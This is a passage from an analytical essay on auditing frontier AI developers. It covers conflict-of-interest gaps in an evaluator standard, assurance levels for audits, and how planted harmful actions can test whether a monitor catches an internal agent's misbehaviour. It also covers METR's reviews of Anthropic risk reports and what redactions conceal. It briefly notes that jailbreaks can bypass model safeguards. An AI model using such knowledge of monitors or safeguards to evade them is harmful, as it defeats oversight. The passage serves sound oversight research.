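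| Section of AEF-1 | Condition | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | The developer did not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator | A competitor of the developer may have such control |
| 2.4 | The evaluator clearly disclosed relevant potential conflicts of interest | No checklist question would reveal a sibling's shares, or a donor's investment in the developer |
| 2.4(3) | The evaluator disclosed any stake that a competitor holds in it | Disclosure doesn't rule the evaluator out |
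| 2.4(5) | The evaluator stated whether staff on the evaluation also work for the developer or a direct competitor | The question misses recent jobs, finished consulting work and pending job offers |

The last gap has already mattered in METR's November assessment of Anthropic. One member of the assessment team was in talks with Anthropic about a job, but the checklist's question about simultaneous employment was accurately answered "No". METR reported the talks in its own process disclosures, which are Bak-Coleman's source, but someone who read only the checklist answer would not learn of them. The scientific journal PNAS asks its authors about interests going back 48 months.

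The gap about competitors affects Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four assessors, because Anthropic invested in it in April 2025. If Anthropic still holds a stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake but wouldn't exclude Goodfire because of it. The public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology have stricter rules for the panels that write their guidelines. Panel members with ties to a competing product can discuss the recommendations it affects but can't vote on them.

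AEF-1 could close most of these gaps with a few more questions. Bak-Coleman objects that it can't stop developers from using future access as leverage. That objection is harder to answer, but no disclosure form could prevent this. The standard still lets readers compare evaluators on the same questions, which they couldn't do when each evaluator chose what to mention. But an evaluator could satisfy all four conditions in the table and still base its conclusion on 400 refusals.

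### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper by Miles Brundage of AVERI and many others, proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that indicate how much confidence an audit can support.

| Level | Evidence | What the auditor can conclude | Position in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company | Mainly the properties of a particular system | The best current practice; recommended for frontier AI generally |
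| AAL-2 | More non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements | Risks across the company as well as in one system | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Takes fewer of the company's assumptions for granted | Greater confidence across the company's systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Strong enough to detect a company that sets out to deceive | No materially significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

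The assurance levels differ from Charnock and colleagues' access levels, which describe what a developer gives an evaluator. An evaluator could receive activations and gradients and still rely on the company's word about which model it was testing, which is a weakness on the assurance scale.

Auditors cannot currently reach AAL-4, and at every level they can reach, a clean result depends on the unstated assumption that the company didn't deceive them. That assumption may be reasonable for a particular company, but an evaluator should state it. METR's 11 weeks inside Anthropic came closer to AAL-2 than most earlier work, though METR was studying one question and not the company's safety as a whole.

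*Frontier AI Auditing* also recommends that every finding state the conditions under which it holds, and lapse when they no longer do. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, shows why. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low. By November Anthropic had finished two more training runs, one in August or September and the other in September or October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The finding was still true, but it didn't cover the company's newest models. METR's conclusion included the date, so readers could see this.

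Published summaries will soon matter more. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July, will require frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to be audited from 1 January 2028 and to publish summaries. *Frontier AI Auditing* would allow public summaries as long as boards, and sometimes regulators, get the full report. Readers would be much less likely to mistake a summary for a general certificate of safety if it gave the assurance level and an expiry condition.

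### Access and evidence

Brookings published *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* on 24 September 2026, less than two weeks after Amodei and Altman promised to let evaluators into their companies. Brookings asked how to make sure that the results would be useful. Public debate often misses the distinction between access and evidence because companies announce access in terms that are easy to count, such as six people or four months.

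Access determines which tests an evaluator can run. A test provides evidence for a claim only if its result would probably have been different had the claim been false. Suppose a company says its monitor catches harmful actions by its internal agents. An evaluator with a desk and a company laptop reads the monitor's documentation, interviews the engineers and finds nothing wrong. The evaluator would probably have found nothing wrong even if the monitor missed a third of the harmful actions. If the evaluator instead plants 50 harmful actions and the monitor catches all of them, that is strong evidence, because a monitor that missed a third would have less than a one in 100 million chance of doing so ((2/3)^50).

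METR had unusually deep access to GPT-5.6 Sol and still had no robust measure of its abilities, while someone with an ordinary account and a good jailbreak can prove in an afternoon that a model's safeguards can be bypassed. Audit reports could therefore supplement assurance levels by stating, for each main conclusion, which result would have led the evaluator to the opposite one. If no possible result would have done so, readers would know that the evaluator had only seen the evidence and hadn't tested the claim.

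Access is still valuable, because the evaluator with the 50 planted actions needed it to run the test.

### METR's review of the February risk report

In its May review, METR found that part of Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion, and it also disclosed a good deal about the review's own limits. In the part METR examined, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy, so the argument relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

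METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) lists the private material it used. Anthropic supplied its internal review of the risk report, some results from monitoring for signs that AI was speeding up the company's research, and the survey questions with notes on how it followed up on the answers. METR also had five passages missing from a public Anthropic report and answers to more than two dozen questions, both from an earlier review.

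METR's strongest objection was to the survey questions. Anthropic had written that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold, which was roughly the ability to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. But the lowest probability participants could choose was "<50% chance", so an employee who thought the chance was 45% would have given the same answer as one who thought it was one in a thousand. Even 16 identical answers therefore couldn't show that the risk was very low.

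Five participants had first given different answers. Anthropic followed up with them by direct message. METR thought this might make people more inclined to play down the risk, though it had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed them. One of the five never answered the question directly, but Anthropic counted that person with the rest.

METR nonetheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests and on months of public use of Opus 4.6 without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. The absence of such reports is better evidence than one small team finding no problem, because so many people were using the model. Outsiders couldn't get this evidence about a model that a company uses only internally.

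On 27 April METR sent Anthropic two versions of the review. The original assessed the risk report as it stood. The updated version left out two criticisms because METR expected Anthropic to fix the problems. One was about the miscounted answer. The other, a minor one, was that Anthropic had omitted the word "modest", which the survey had used to describe how much extra tooling the model would get. The original reported a significant issue with how Anthropic presented its evidence, and the updated version did not. METR published both and recommended that readers refer to the original.

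When reviewers show a developer their draft, the developer can correct the mistakes they found before publication, and the public then sees a review that finds little wrong. The corrections improve the developer's report, but readers also want to know how many mistakes there were, since that helps them judge the company's next report. Publishing both versions of the report would let Anthropic correct its mistakes and keep a public record of them.

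METR also stated that Anthropic could have redacted parts of the review but did not. That statement applied only to the review. The risk report relied heavily on internal evidence that the public couldn't see, and METR did not assess whether Anthropic should have withheld it. Anthropic could also have vetoed the entire review, but it let METR say publicly throughout that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if the review had never appeared.

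### Is it enough to disclose the limits?

METR tried out redaction statements in a 2025 pilot with Anthropic. It read both the full and the redacted drafts of a risk report and commented on what was missing. Defenders of restricted evaluations can point to such statements and argue that readers who know an evaluation's limits can account for them.

*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with an unusually detailed statement about redactions. METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had made redactions and whether any findings depended significantly on redacted information. It reports that most of the evidence it found most informative is missing, and a table lists the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. But some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what had been redacted. METR acknowledges that much of the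 hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that the public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than it should on a question this important.

METR's result in that assessment was also an absence, because it found no bottlenecks. Here the absence is alarming, since a bottleneck would have been reassuring. Because the analysis is redacted, readers can't tell how hard METR searched or how a bottleneck would have appeared in the data, which is the same difficulty they have with our second team.

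Readers can infer less from a redaction when a company also redacts many favourable passages, even for good reasons. Suppose half of the passages a company might redact are unfavourable to it, and it redacts all of those. If it also redacts 10% of the favourable ones to protect trade secrets, a redacted passage has a 91% chance of being unfavourable, and suspicion is reasonable. If it redacts 90% of the favourable ones, the chance is only 53%, and readers can infer almost nothing from a redaction. Anthropic's reason in November, that the details could help other developers go faster, would justify redacting favourable and unfavourable passages alike.

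Anthropic's August risk report shows what a public version can conceal. It stated publicly that AI was speeding up the company's research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version put the central estimate just below two. It said this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true overall figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

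The public sentence was accurate, but it would have been just as accurate if the estimate had been 1.2. Telling readers that a fuller version existed wouldn't have shown them which was closer. Because METR had seen the private version, it could say in its review of the same report that the July models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Disclosing the limits therefore helps, but it isn't enough to support a conclusion that depends on the missing material. Evaluators could also say whether the redacted evidence would make a reader more worried, less worried or neither. That answer would carry at most log₂ 3 (about 1.6) bits of information, far too little to help a competitor build anything. METR's remark about "roughly two" came close to such a statement.

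Sometimes the evaluators would disagree, as METR's staff partly did in November, and would have to say so. Readers would still have to trust the evaluator's judgement. The developer would also have to agree in the contract to accept the statement, before either side knew its contents.
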